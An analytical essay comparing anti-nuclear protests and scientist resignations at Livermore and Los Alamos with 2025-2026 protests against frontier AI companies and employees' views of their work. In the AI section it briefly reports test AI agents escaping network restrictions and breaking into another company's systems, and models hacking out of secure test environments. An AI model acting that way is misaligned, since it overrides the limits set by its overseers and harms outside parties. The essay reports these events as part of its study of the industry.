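The Livermore Action Group reconsidered its methods within three months of the June 1983 blockade. Haber, who helped draft the new strategy, wrote that 20 per cent fewer people had taken part than the year before. By Stallone's figures, arrests fell by about a quarter. Thirty or forty people were doing most of the organising, and people with jobs and families found it hard to belong to a group that gave most of its respect to those who went to jail. After two days of debate, a month apart, the group agreed to plan campaigns over several months and to add legal demonstrations, education and community organising to its blockades.

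Haber's list of the group's achievements includes the blockades themselves, a network of more than 2,000 activists, and a way of making decisions by consensus. She didn't claim that any scientist had changed his mind, or count it as a failure that none had. The group wanted a mass movement that could end the arms race, and it judged itself by whether the movement was growing. It would have welcomed persuading the people in the cars, but its strategy did not depend on doing so.

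In *Can the Scientists of War Turn to Peace?* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1992), a blockader recalled spending "several exhilarating days" in the county jail ten years earlier, imagining what the laboratory's scientists could do for human needs. The writer admitted that few of those ideas "penetrated the front gate". By 1992, though, the directors of Los Alamos and Sandia were themselves proposing to work on energy, transport and cleaning up nuclear waste. They wanted to avoid layoffs, as cuts in the superpowers' arsenals had taken away much of the reason for weapons research.

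According to the writer's sources inside the laboratories, many scientists would "wholeheartedly embrace" civilian work if they had the choice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a decade of protest had made them devoted to the bomb, and fits much better with what they had told Gusterson, that they came for the science and the equipment. However, people who fear losing their jobs tend to be enthusiastic about new ones. There were also exceptions, such as Lowell Wood of Livermore, who shouted "Nukes forever!", only half joking, at a press conference about using enormous nuclear explosives against asteroids.

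### The end of testing

The halt in nuclear testing troubled the scientists more than any blockade had. The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992. The next month President Bush signed a law that halted testing for nine months, and President Clinton extended the moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*.

Public pressure helped to end US nuclear testing, much of it far from Livermore. Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) describes how the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing on 6 August 1985. The Reagan administration did not follow him, but his decision had a substantial effect on Western opinion. People in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union conducted most of its tests, increasingly opposed them. Democrats in Congress pressed Reagan and Bush to stop testing if other countries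 did. American antinuclear campaigners were part of the public these politicians listened to, but nobody can say how much difference the protesters in the road at Livermore made. The change came through an act of Congress, which did not need the scientists' agreement.

*TRUTH is Generated HERE* reports that the law stopped work so abruptly that experiments were left hanging half-assembled over the Nevada desert. The anthropologist who wrote it had gone to Los Alamos to study something else, and her profession set off jokes there. A physicist said he could see why an anthropologist would want to study people who were "becoming a bunch of relics". An engineer asked whether anthropologists didn't usually study dinosaurs, then remembered, with a slightly sarcastic laugh, that he and his colleagues were dinosaurs. But a senior engineer whose office was covered with souvenirs from twenty years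 of tests asked her seriously, "how do you save a dying culture?"

These people had lost confidence in their future, which is different from doubting that the work was right. The same author found that deterrence still strongly motivated thousands of laboratory staff. Gusterson told Caldicott that the designers were somewhat bitter that they could no longer test complete weapons, and he told MIT News that they most feared disappearing as a community. Tests had also been the "pass/fail" exam for picking out the most promising designers, according to Government Executive (1998). A group of Livermore designers once sang Gusterson a blues about going to Amarillo, the city near the Pantex plant, to look for "my sweet '533", presumably a weapon, and finding it laid out on something long and white.

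The moratorium also contradicted the laboratory leaders' claim that they needed more tests to be sure the weapons were reliable. In May 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary invited the laboratory directors to Washington to make that case. To their dismay, she also invited physicists who favoured a test ban, including Ray Kidder of Livermore, as Gusterson recounts in his Institute for Advanced Study essay. The directors didn't get their tests. George Miller, a former director of Livermore, later wrote in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the country had kept its confidence in the weapons without testing since 1992, which suggests that committed people don't always believe harder when events go against them.

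Money probably explains this better than psychology does. Gusterson told Caldicott that the laboratories struck a bargain with the Clinton administration and got more money for not testing than they had received for testing. After that, their budgets depended on the claim that computers and lasers could replace nuclear tests.

Not all of Livermore's staff accepted that claim. Gusterson told MIT News in 1996 that the debate over a test ban "really split the lab" between generations. Older scientists still thought they had to explode bombs to know whether they worked, while younger ones thought they could simulate some aspects of a test. Nobody can prove the older scientists wrong without exploding an old warhead, and they had seen designs that looked sound on paper fail. But they had also spent their careers learning a skill that only testing required, and the younger scientists were going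 to spend theirs on simulations. Both generations took for granted that the country should keep the weapons.

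## Who left the laboratories and what part protest played

An employee who came to think the country should give up its nuclear weapons, or who objected to something else his laboratory did, could leave, or stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these exit and voice. Some people did both, arguing until they gave up and resigned, or resigning and continuing to argue from outside.

Most people whose reasons for leaving are on record did not leave because of protesters. Campaigners gave one man some of the information that led him to resign, but more often they helped publicise a decision that someone had made independently.

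### A chemist who came to clean up

Andreas Toupadakis, a chemist born in Greece, worked at Los Alamos before Livermore hired him in August 1998. According to *Scientist quits Lawrence Livermore Lab and Condemns Nuclear Weapons*, a bulletin from the antinuclear group Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, he took the Livermore job to do environmental work. He believed the United States was dismantling its warheads and needed help burying the waste. Livermore put him in its weapons programme instead, where he worked on maintaining and refurbishing warheads.

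He first refused to work on weapons and looked for an environmental or non-proliferation job inside the laboratory, but decided that all the work there supported the weapons directly or indirectly. He resigned on 31 January 2000. In an open letter, he asked everyone at such places, from secretaries and custodians to scientists, to withhold their skills from weapons work.

In the passages of the letter that campaigners published, Toupadakis gives as his reasons his conscience and the difference between the job he had accepted and the one he got. He doesn't mention demonstrators, which is some evidence that protest had not persuaded him, since the campaigners had good reason to publish any sentence crediting them. He had also seen several cases of dangerous plutonium handling at Los Alamos, which gave him his own reasons to distrust the laboratories.

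The peace movement did help Toupadakis once he had decided to resign. A month later, the Institute for Public Accuracy offered journalists interviews with him in a release titled *Scientist's Resignation Raises Questions About Nuclear Policy*. Ted Taylor, who had worked on American nuclear weapons for decades before becoming a critic, applauded him in the same release. Toupadakis wanted the laboratories to obtain informed consent from everyone they hired and to stop inviting students to visit. He said scientists accepted comfortable positions, came to depend on the security, and then justified the work by "playing tricks on their own minds".

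### The programmer and the B61

Campaigners played a larger part in the resignation of Isaac Trotts, a 25-year-old computer scientist whom Livermore recruited in October 2000 at $85,000 a year. His group developed ways to view simulated warhead explosions in three dimensions, as part of the supercomputing programme that supported the stockpile without nuclear tests. According to the Tri-Valley CAREs press release *Scientist Quits Stockpile Stewardship* (Kelley, 2001), he asked about the programme at his interview, and the recruiters assured him that nobody was developing new weapons. He thought he would help prevent warheads from exploding by accident or polluting the environment.

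He had been a little uneasy from the start. As his unease grew, he searched the web and found sites run by the laboratories' critics. Much of what he learned came from Department of Energy documents that Tri-Valley CAREs had obtained about modifications to existing warheads. In February 2001 he found a 1999 State Department report on the B61, a bomb that the laboratories had modified to penetrate the earth before exploding. According to the report, computer models from his own programme had greatly assisted the design and certification of the modified weapon. He called the report the "smoking gun" and resigned two days later.

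The laboratory denied deceiving him, according to two newspaper reports reproduced in Marylia Kelley's *Chronicle+Herald/LLNL scientist quits weapons work* (2001). In one, David Schwoegler, a spokesman, said that recruiters told every scientist in unclassified terms what the job would involve, and that Trotts could have asked questions. He said that Los Alamos had carried out the B61 modification, but that some scientists in Livermore's computing programme did work on modifications, which was no secret. He also pointed out that Trotts did not yet have a security clearance. In the other report, a spokesman said that Livermore had stopped designing weapons in 1992. He said that modifying warheads for new military needs had openly been part of the stockpile programme since 1993 and did not alter their nuclear components.

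These accounts can be reconciled. A laboratory can truthfully say that it designs no new warheads while it gives old ones new uses, and a recruit can take that as a promise that it will only keep the old ones safe. Trotts conceded that he might have been naive. But he had asked about what worried him, and Schwoegler's later remark that "new capabilities are part of weapons modifications" would have answered him better than the reply he remembered. The laboratory was right that nobody had shown that Trotts's own software helped to modify the B61, but he was objecting to the programme and to what he expected it to do next.

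The campaigners were only part of the cause, since Trotts was uneasy before he read anything from them and the decisive document came from the government. Without their sites, though, he might not have known what to look for. They influenced him by collecting official documents and putting them where a worried employee could find them, which is very different from staging a blockade.

Tri-Valley CAREs also helped him to speak out. On 15 March 2001 Trotts appeared at a press conference at the laboratory's visitors' centre, with Toupadakis there to support him, and then at another in San Francisco. He released a five-page letter urging his former colleagues to refuse the work. Kelley was certain that others would follow him. Her group planned to give the letter to current and prospective employees and to visit the universities where Livermore recruited. With three other organisations, it had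 also just launched a campaign asking scientists to renounce work on weapons of mass destruction. These efforts could succeed without any resignations if students who read the letter chose to work elsewhere.

### The quarrel over the X-ray laser

Roy Woodruff was far more senior than Toupadakis or Trotts, and he did not object to nuclear weapons. He was Livermore's associate director for defence systems for five years, in charge of its weapons research. One of the projects was the X-ray laser, which was supposed to use a nuclear explosion in space to fire beams at Soviet missiles. Edward Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood promoted it in Washington. Woodruff thought they were exaggerating and tried to correct their claims, according to *UC Berkeley* (Hardman, 2016), an essay on the university and its whistleblowers.

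Woodruff gave up his administrative post in October 1985 to do research full-time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab*. The journal Science had just reported that badly calibrated instruments cast doubt on a test of the laser earlier that year. Woodruff insisted that "the events are absolutely unconnected", and the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, agreed. Hardman writes instead that Woodruff resigned because the laboratory had silenced him, and that it moved him to a menial job in a "windowless cubbyhole". Both accounts could be true, because Woodruff denied only that the Science article prompted his decision, and he could still have resigned over Teller's claims.

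Woodruff probably stayed at Livermore for more than four years after giving up the post. Hardman also writes that he went straight to a new job at Los Alamos, but Hardman cites a 1990 article whose headline announces Woodruff's departure from Livermore.

Protest played no part in the dispute. Woodruff had spent 21 years at Livermore, and he moved to the other laboratory that designed warheads. Outsiders took up his case afterwards. Between 1986 and 1990, about a dozen Berkeley professors kept the faculty informed about controversies at Livermore, including his treatment. Government auditors also reported on the affair, but in January 1989 five of the eight scientists involved in their interviews said the report had misrepresented them. A congressional subcommittee then arranged to interview 50 people about whether Teller and Wood had oversold the laser and whether Livermore had punished Woodruff.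 Its chairman accused the university's lawyers of obstructing the inquiry by questioning witnesses first. Hardman took many of these details from one professor's papers, so they reflect the critics' side.

Woodruff's colleagues could check Teller's claims against the results of a test, an advantage few moral dissenters had. Woodruff also headed the weapons programme. A junior designer who thought the bomb was immoral had little reason to start an argument inside the laboratory if even Woodruff could not win one.

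Peter Hagelstein, who had worked out the basic theory of the laser, left the following year. Time reported that he came to Livermore as a 20-year-old student hoping to build X-ray lasers for biology and medicine, and ended up in what some people called a "bomb shop". When he first saw the barbed wire and armed guards in 1975, he nearly went home, but he stayed because he met interesting people. According to the jacket of Broad's *Star Warriors* (1985), he had never wanted to work on weapons.

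Hagelstein wouldn't say why he was leaving Livermore, so the reported reasons came from other people. The Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Project Dealt Blow as Key Scientist Quits* (1986) quoted colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he had accepted a teaching and non-military research post. They said he had problems with Livermore's management, was troubled by weapons research and wanted to return to a university. One of them, Richard Adler, thought Hagelstein had overcome his moral concerns. Steve Maxon, a senior physicist on the laser, doubted that morality had much to do with his leaving. A press report reprinted in The Scientist's *So They Say* gives a stranger account, in which Hagelstein sold his house, called the laboratory to say he had flu, and went into hiding.

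Maxon was still working on the weapon and may have preferred an explanation that did not reflect badly on it. But Hagelstein had also found a way to do civilian work at Livermore, where in 1984 his team got an X-ray laser to work using a large conventional laser instead of a bomb. He could probably have avoided weapons work without leaving, so the complaints about management and the attraction of a university may well have influenced his decision too. None of these accounts links his departure to the protests.

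### Arguing from inside

Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder, both Livermore physicists, dissented for years without resigning. DeWitt criticised the laboratory publicly from the mid-1970s, and called Teller and Wood "super salesmen for hypothetical new weapons systems". Kidder, who worked there from 1956 until he retired in 1990, testified for a magazine called The Progressive in 1979, when the government went to court to stop it from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb worked. Both men's dissent began before the first blockade, so the blockades cannot have prompted it.

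Kidder's expertise gave him an influence that no protester had. Energy Secretary O'Leary could invite him in 1993 to argue against the laboratory directors on testing because he had spent 35 years at Livermore. He had retired by then, but officials still took his objections seriously. In 1997 he called the stockpile programme misguided, partly because it would introduce unnecessary changes in warhead materials. A year later the government's arms control agency asked him to review some issues in remanufacturing warheads, but the Energy Department refused to show him the classified material he needed, although he held the right clearance.

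A physicist who had resigned in 1960 could not have done any of this, which is a good argument for staying. That argument is weaker for someone who thinks the weapons themselves are wrong. Kidder could do the laboratory's work with a clear conscience while opposing particular tests and programmes, but a pacifist would have had to spend decades contributing to something he thought evil in the hope of one day being consulted.

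James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, wrote an article calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons. According to the Committee of Concerned Scientists (2014), he wrote it in his own time, stated that the views were his own, and got the laboratory's clearance before publishing it. In February 2013 his supervisor told him that senior managers wanted copies of all his publications. The laboratory then classified the article, which was already in print, and eventually dismissed him after 17 years there, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique of the arms race* (2014).

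Physics Today's *Ernest Moniz asked to intervene in firing of Los Alamos National Laboratory scientist* (2014) mentions a procedural dispute before the dismissal, while the Federation of American Scientists, which supports arms control, believed that the laboratory was retaliating. The Federation's explanation seems more likely because, although a reviewer can miss a secret, classifying an article that anyone could already read protected very little. Other employees almost certainly saw the dismissal as a warning.

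Marylia Kelley told Physics Today that one of her group's biggest successes was "making it okay to talk about the laboratory" in Livermore. If she was right, protest may have done more to help people speak openly about the laboratory than to make them leave it. But if her story about the scientist whose wife belonged to the group is true, protest also led to one employee's departure, by alarming his boss rather than by changing his mind about the work.

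### What leaving cost

Toupadakis resigned after about seventeen months at Livermore, and Trotts after about four. Neither man designed warheads. Trotts was 25, his work was unclassified, and many companies could use his skill in displaying complicated data in three dimensions. Leaving was harder on Toupadakis, who a month later was teaching part-time for a small fraction of his old salary and had no health insurance.

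A warhead designer in his forties would have found leaving harder still, because only two laboratories in the country wanted his main skill. Woodruff could go to Los Alamos when his position at Livermore became difficult, but that move was no solution for a designer who objected to the bomb. A designer also could not easily show a university what he had achieved, because his best work was secret. Even Hagelstein, whose published doctoral thesis on short-wavelength lasers gave other physicists something to judge him by, had to start at MIT without tenure. A designer who stayed also kept a generous pension and the friends who made up much of his life in a laboratory town.

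Secrecy also limited what people could say when they left. Trotts could hold a press conference because everything he cited was public. A designer who had learned about warhead modifications from classified reports could not legally have explained them. He would have had to give vague reasons or keep quiet, and either would have made his resignation less useful to the campaigners and less persuasive to his colleagues.

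These obstacles make the small number of resignations hard to interpret. We would expect few people to resign if hardly anyone had doubts, or if many had doubts but the obstacles kept them from leaving.

### How many left

Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety cited antinuclear activists who called Toupadakis's resignation "a rare and perhaps unprecedented case". Jacqueline Cabasso, who directed the Western States Legal Foundation, said that no scientist in the prime of his career had ever before left a high-paying, permanent weapons job "to wholeheartedly join the peace movement". This narrow category leaves out Donald King, who was an administrator, and anyone who quietly took a university job. It also leaves out the man who gave up weapons work after an explosion terrified him, unless he became an activist. Cabasso was well placed to know who had joined the movement, but she had no way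 of counting the people who left weapons work without joining it.

If one in twenty of Livermore's 7,500 employees left in an ordinary year, that was 375 people, and outsiders would not have noticed if ten or fifteen of them left partly because the blockades had disturbed them. Some people may also have moved from warheads to energy research within Livermore, the kind of transfer that Toupadakis wanted but did not find.

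Personnel records could provide better evidence. If the blockades drove people away, resignations from Livermore's weapons divisions should have risen in 1982 and 1983 compared with those at Los Alamos, which had no mass blockades. The comparison would have to account for the job market, because a physicist near San Francisco had more employers to choose from than one in northern New Mexico. Without such figures, we can say that public resignations for reasons of conscience were rare, but not how many people quietly left for the same reasons.

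### Departures after testing ended

Far more people left after the last nuclear test, in 1992. According to *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, Los Alamos cut its workforce from about 15,600 to fewer than 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. From 1993 to 1996 it hired about 115 scientists and engineers, while more than 400 left. A geophysicist there remembered the laboratory as "in free-fall", with people telling one another that they would never sell their houses and should just walk away.

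These figures can't be compared directly with resignations, since many of the people they cover lost their jobs in the cuts or had nothing to do with warheads. Others retired. One group of Los Alamos physicists who specialised in measuring nuclear tests lost most of its members to retirement between 1996 and 2000. The remaining work also appealed less to some people. Several scientists at Livermore told Gusterson that looking after old warheads was boring, and one compared it to "polishing turds".

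There is no sign that these people had come to agree with the protesters, and some wanted testing to resume. In 1999 an anthropologist asked a former test site engineer, who was showing new weapons engineers around, whether he missed the work. "Of course I miss testing," he snapped. He said he would like to make every world leader watch an explosion, so that none of them ever forgot what they were dealing with.

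The loss of experienced staff worried the laboratories because it threatened their ability to do the work. In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study how scientists acquire knowledge, argued that much of a weapons designer's skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working with others and cannot fully write it down. If everyone who had taken part in nuclear tests retired without passing on that skill, nuclear weapons might in a limited sense be "uninvented". Toupadakis later hoped for a similar result when he asked his colleagues to withhold their skills as a matter of conscience.

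The laboratories tried to preserve their veterans' knowledge. Sandia videotaped groups of veterans talking about their projects, and Los Alamos archived old records and set up a two-year course in which senior designers trained new ones. One Los Alamos retiree annotated data from a 1980s test, because someone who had never worked on a test might not know what could have distorted the readings. Many senior designers and engineers thought these efforts were inadequate.

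But the laboratories also found new people. One recruit on the Los Alamos course had a doctorate in high-energy physics from an Ivy League university and thought working on a nuclear explosion was "like reading data from a star". As long as the government spent several billion dollars a year on the stockpile, a few resignations could do little to stop the work. George Chapline, a leading scientist on the X-ray laser, had said that "you don't replace a Peter Hagelstein". The government later cut the laser's budget and abandoned it, but the disappointing tests explain this better than Hagelstein's departure. Kelley's plan to discourage students from applying might have done the laboratories more harm than resignations could, but Los Alamos was still hiring in 2006.

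## How employees of frontier AI companies see their work and the protests against it

After he resigned from Livermore, Andreas Toupadakis asked the people still working on weapons to withhold their skills. Protesters made a similar request of OpenAI and Anthropic employees on September 17, 2026, when dozens of people marched from OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to Anthropic's offices and on to City Hall. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, they called on employees of both companies to leave their jobs and push for international limits on AI. They also wanted the companies to stop developing more powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards.

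### Protests outside the offices

In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside AI company offices. Michael Trazzi, a former AI researcher and filmmaker, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office. He has been urging its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit to ending the race to build ever more capable AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat*.

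Trazzi founded Stop the AI Race, which held marches in San Francisco in 2026. By his own count, nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in March. On 11 July about 400 marched past OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Financial Express (2026). *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) gives a similar figure. At both marches, protesters demanded that the head of each major AI company publicly commit to pausing work on frontier models if every other major company credibly did the same. Later in July the group protested outside Anthropic and planned to return every day until it got what it wanted, but it is unclear how long it did so.

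Protesters also marched in London to demand a pause in the development of advanced AI. In February more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, and in late November hundreds joined a march organised by Pause AI UK, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

Some of the smaller protests were odder or had broader aims. *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) describes demonstrators in hot pink vests who entered the lobby of an OpenAI office near Seattle in August, carrying balloons and singing "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". They were presumably referring to an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past network restrictions and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 20 October about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI in San Francisco, as part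 of a walkout in 50 cities, to demand a freeze on AI development while Congress wrote rules for it. Some of their signs were about data centres' water use, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. Many called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported that by 2:30 p.m. police had handcuffed at least four people for blocking the lobby doors, including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI. A police lieutenant said all four would get a ticket and a court date and be released. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, relaying a Guardian report, put the crowd at about three dozen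 at 11 a.m., so most of the protesters probably came later.

Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates on a hunger strike outside the same building. He wanted Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, stop training AI and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, 2026). He said he would end his strike if any one of eight conditions was met (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). He was on his tenth day when *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described the gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

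The July march was about a tenth the size of the crowd at the Livermore blockade on 21 June 1982. Police arrested more than 300 times as many people at Livermore that day as they did at Anthropic in November. Protesters sometimes kept Livermore physicists from getting to work, while AI researchers could usually walk past the protesters they encountered.

### How employees describe their work

The evidence about AI employees is much thinner than what Gusterson gathered from two years of lunches, church services and long interviews. It consists mostly of posts on X, open letters and remarks that journalists reported, all from people who chose to speak. Most of the frankest statements come from employees of one company, Anthropic.

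In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about AI. He said his colleagues in the field sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he and others there did worry about this. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036 and Coxon's date was 2030, so Hubinger confirmed the fear but not necessarily the date.

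Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that the people developing AI think it could wipe out humanity, and that senior staff worry about this more than junior staff do. In his view, companies still carry on because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. He also said researchers had no reliable way to make AI systems act as people intend (known as alignment), only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

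Marks and Hubinger are not a representative sample of Anthropic's employees. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that the company had about 5,300 employees when it filed to sell shares, up from about 1,000 in November 2024. At least four in five had therefore been there for less than two years. If Marks is right that senior people are more worried, this may be partly because they joined when the company was small and concern about AI was a main reason to work there. Someone who joined in 2026 to sell software to banks may rarely think about extinction, just as a Livermore machinist rarely thought about Soviet strategy.

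Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training AI to operate computers, and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. He quit about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh 2026). He had joined largely because he believed the world would be better off if the people developing AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He still thinks that Anthropic selects altruistic people. Zarkesh had a moral argument for the job before he took it, whereas many of the physicists drawn to Livermore by the "toy shop" worked theirs out only afterwards.

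Others probably had more ordinary reasons for staying. Pho wrote that the share sale had made a new crop of paper millionaires in San Francisco, and a large shareholding can keep someone in a job at least as well as a Livermore pension could. That is a reason to discount employees' confidence that their work does good. It is less of a reason to discount their fears, because people with a large stake in a company don't usually gain by saying that its product might kill everyone. Some critics think they do gain, because frightening claims make the product sound powerful. Anthropic said in its filing that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Pho treated this as part of the selling point. But companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

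Some employees worry that AI will take their own jobs. Briefly's news summary *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes a staff member who wrote in an internal survey of "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". At Google, which owns DeepMind, more than 4,500 workers signed a petition in 2026 for protection against layoffs. Dan Freedman, a software engineer there, said he had to worry that AI "might get good enough at my job to replace me". The weapons designers also feared for their jobs, but they expected to lose them to a test ban or a budget cut.

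Companies and their executives describe the work in more flattering terms. In its filing, which was addressed to investors, Anthropic lists a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" among its advantages and says its mission attracts researchers who want to contribute to a better future. Executives can also be pessimistic. The day before Coxon's resignation made the news, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, warned that the world was unprepared for what was coming.

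### What employees make of the protesters

Little is on record about what current employees think of the protesters. In July a Los Angeles Times reporter watched workers walk in and out of Anthropic's office past a large black flag with the protesters' name on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to the newspaper's questions, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to KALW for its report *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). The companies' silence is poor evidence of what their staff think, because a press office may keep quiet for legal reasons while employees argue about the protest among themselves.

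Some people in the industry have joined the protests. Financial Express reported that AI workers were among the July marchers, but not which companies they worked for. Coxon went to the November protest two months after leaving Anthropic, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, was there too. Coxon told reporters that "the companies are the problem", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Marks and Hubinger had publicly answered Coxon within a day or so of his resignation in September. They were answering a former colleague, but he was making much the same case as the protesters. The equivalent at Livermore would have been Roy Woodruff quitting the weapons programme and joining the protesters who sat in the road.

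David Krueger, an AI professor who runs a non-profit that warns about AI risk, spoke at the November protest but doubted that it would influence Anthropic's employees. He said some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". IBTimes UK took him to mean that they had accepted the company's approach too readily. That is more plausible than the reading that they do not see the danger, which the posts by Marks and Hubinger contradict. Zarkesh called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese news report based on Business Insider. Zarkesh also praised the company's research and its efforts to get AI regulated, so he wasn't speaking only out of resentment.

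The protesters have mostly aimed their anger at executives. Trazzi told the Los Angeles Times that the problem was "not the companies themselves being evil", but a race that would end in AI too clever to control. He had also led a crowd in chanting expletives about Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Protesters ask ordinary employees to resign instead. It is hard to say whether employees find this gentler, since Anne Symens-Bucher came to doubt that nuclear test site workers could tell disapproval of their work from disapproval of them.

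### The argument for building it

An employee who thinks AI could kill everyone, and who builds it anyway, needs a reason. Marks's remark about less responsible competitors gives a short version. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone will soon build extremely powerful AI, whether or not any one group refuses.
2. That AI could cause a catastrophe, and a careful developer is less likely to cause one than a careless one.
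3. People who worry about safety will be careful, even when it costs them money or time.
4. They can make much difference only at or near the front of the field, where they can study the most capable systems and influence rivals and governments.
5. It is therefore better for them to build powerful AI than to leave it to others.

Many protesters' demands respond to the first premise. Supporters of recursive self-improvement say that if one company or country stops, another will carry on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Trazzi's group therefore asked each company to pause on the condition that all the others did, and Callender asked for a treaty between the United States and China. The nuclear freeze campaign likewise asked both superpowers to stop, so that neither would have to trust the other's goodwill.

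Tom's Hardware doubts that such treaties could work, because nobody can see a model being trained from outside. This is only partly true, since the largest data centres are enormous, use a great deal of electricity and would be hard to hide. But an inspector outside could not tell whether the computers were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Large underground nuclear tests were easier to detect because they shook the ground. It is therefore reasonable to predict that the race won't stop, but this is a weaker excuse for the companies to continue, since they help decide whether it does. According to the protesters' website, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked in January about a collective pause, and the marchers were asking the other companies' leaders to say the same.

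The second premise depends on what a careful developer can do. If Marks is right that there is no reliable way to align these systems, careful developers lack the most important safety tool. He also said that models from several developers had recently hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies. A careful company might notice an escape sooner or delay a release, but without a reliable way to align its models, it would be only somewhat safer than a careless one.

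Zarkesh's letter is mainly about the third premise. He accepts that Anthropic's people mean well, but argues that their good intentions are the source of the problem. If you think your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and it becomes easier to justify compromising on safety to stay there. He writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. Mrinank Sharma, another researcher who left Anthropic, wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Global News. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things Anthropic had done in a year that he thought undermined its safety commitments.

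A defender can reply that compromising to keep the careful company ahead may be right if a worse one would otherwise take the lead. The reply is valid, but people can use it to excuse nearly any compromise. It also relies on the company's opinion of its rivals, which Zarkesh thinks is biased. He argues that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors because it justifies its work by distrusting them, and he now thinks he himself was too prejudiced against Altman. If the staff of two companies each believe the other company is the reckless one, both will race, and at least one group will be wrong.

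In early December, Amodei did say the company would slow some of its work on the next generation of models for safety reasons. This is a sacrifice of a kind, and so some evidence for the third premise. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the delay lasts and whether a rival takes the lead in the meantime.

Amodei supports the fourth premise, influence, with what he calls a "race to the top", in which safety practices spread from leading companies to the rest. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own success, but it is believable because companies compete hard for researchers. However, this pressure works only for practices that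 recruits notice and care about, and a company could copy those while neglecting others. Zarkesh objects that you can't lead by example once you have alienated the people you hope will follow.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't account for how another strong competitor would affect the race. In a made-up example, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if only careless companies build powerful AI, and a careful company's research and example would cut it to 15 per cent. But if the careful company's presence also made everyone hurry, leaving less time to find a way of controlling the systems, and that added seven percentage points, the risk would rise to 22 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people best placed to estimate them work for the companies.

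Employees can also use the argument to answer the marchers who asked them to quit. If the worried people leave, only people who aren't worried will remain. But this would be true at every company in every year, however badly things were going, so an employee who relies on it should decide in advance what would make them leave.

### Building AI and building bombs

Like the argument from deterrence, this one holds that people may make something they think is dangerous because someone worse would have it anyway. But a warhead is supposed to stop the other side from using its own, while a careful company's model does not stop a careless company's model from going wrong. The AI argument is closer to the reasoning of the Los Alamos engineer who thought she might as well do the work so that it would be done right. Unlike her reasoning, it includes reasons, in its second and third premises, why the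 result would be safer if these people made it, so it is a better argument than hers if those premises are true.

A country can also deter attack without leading the arms race, and Robert McNamara thought a few hundred warheads were enough. Anthropic's earlier plan to stay near the frontier was something like his minimum deterrence, and its later plan was like the constant modernisation that Paul Brown preferred. In both fields, the more ambitious plan gave its supporters more interesting work.

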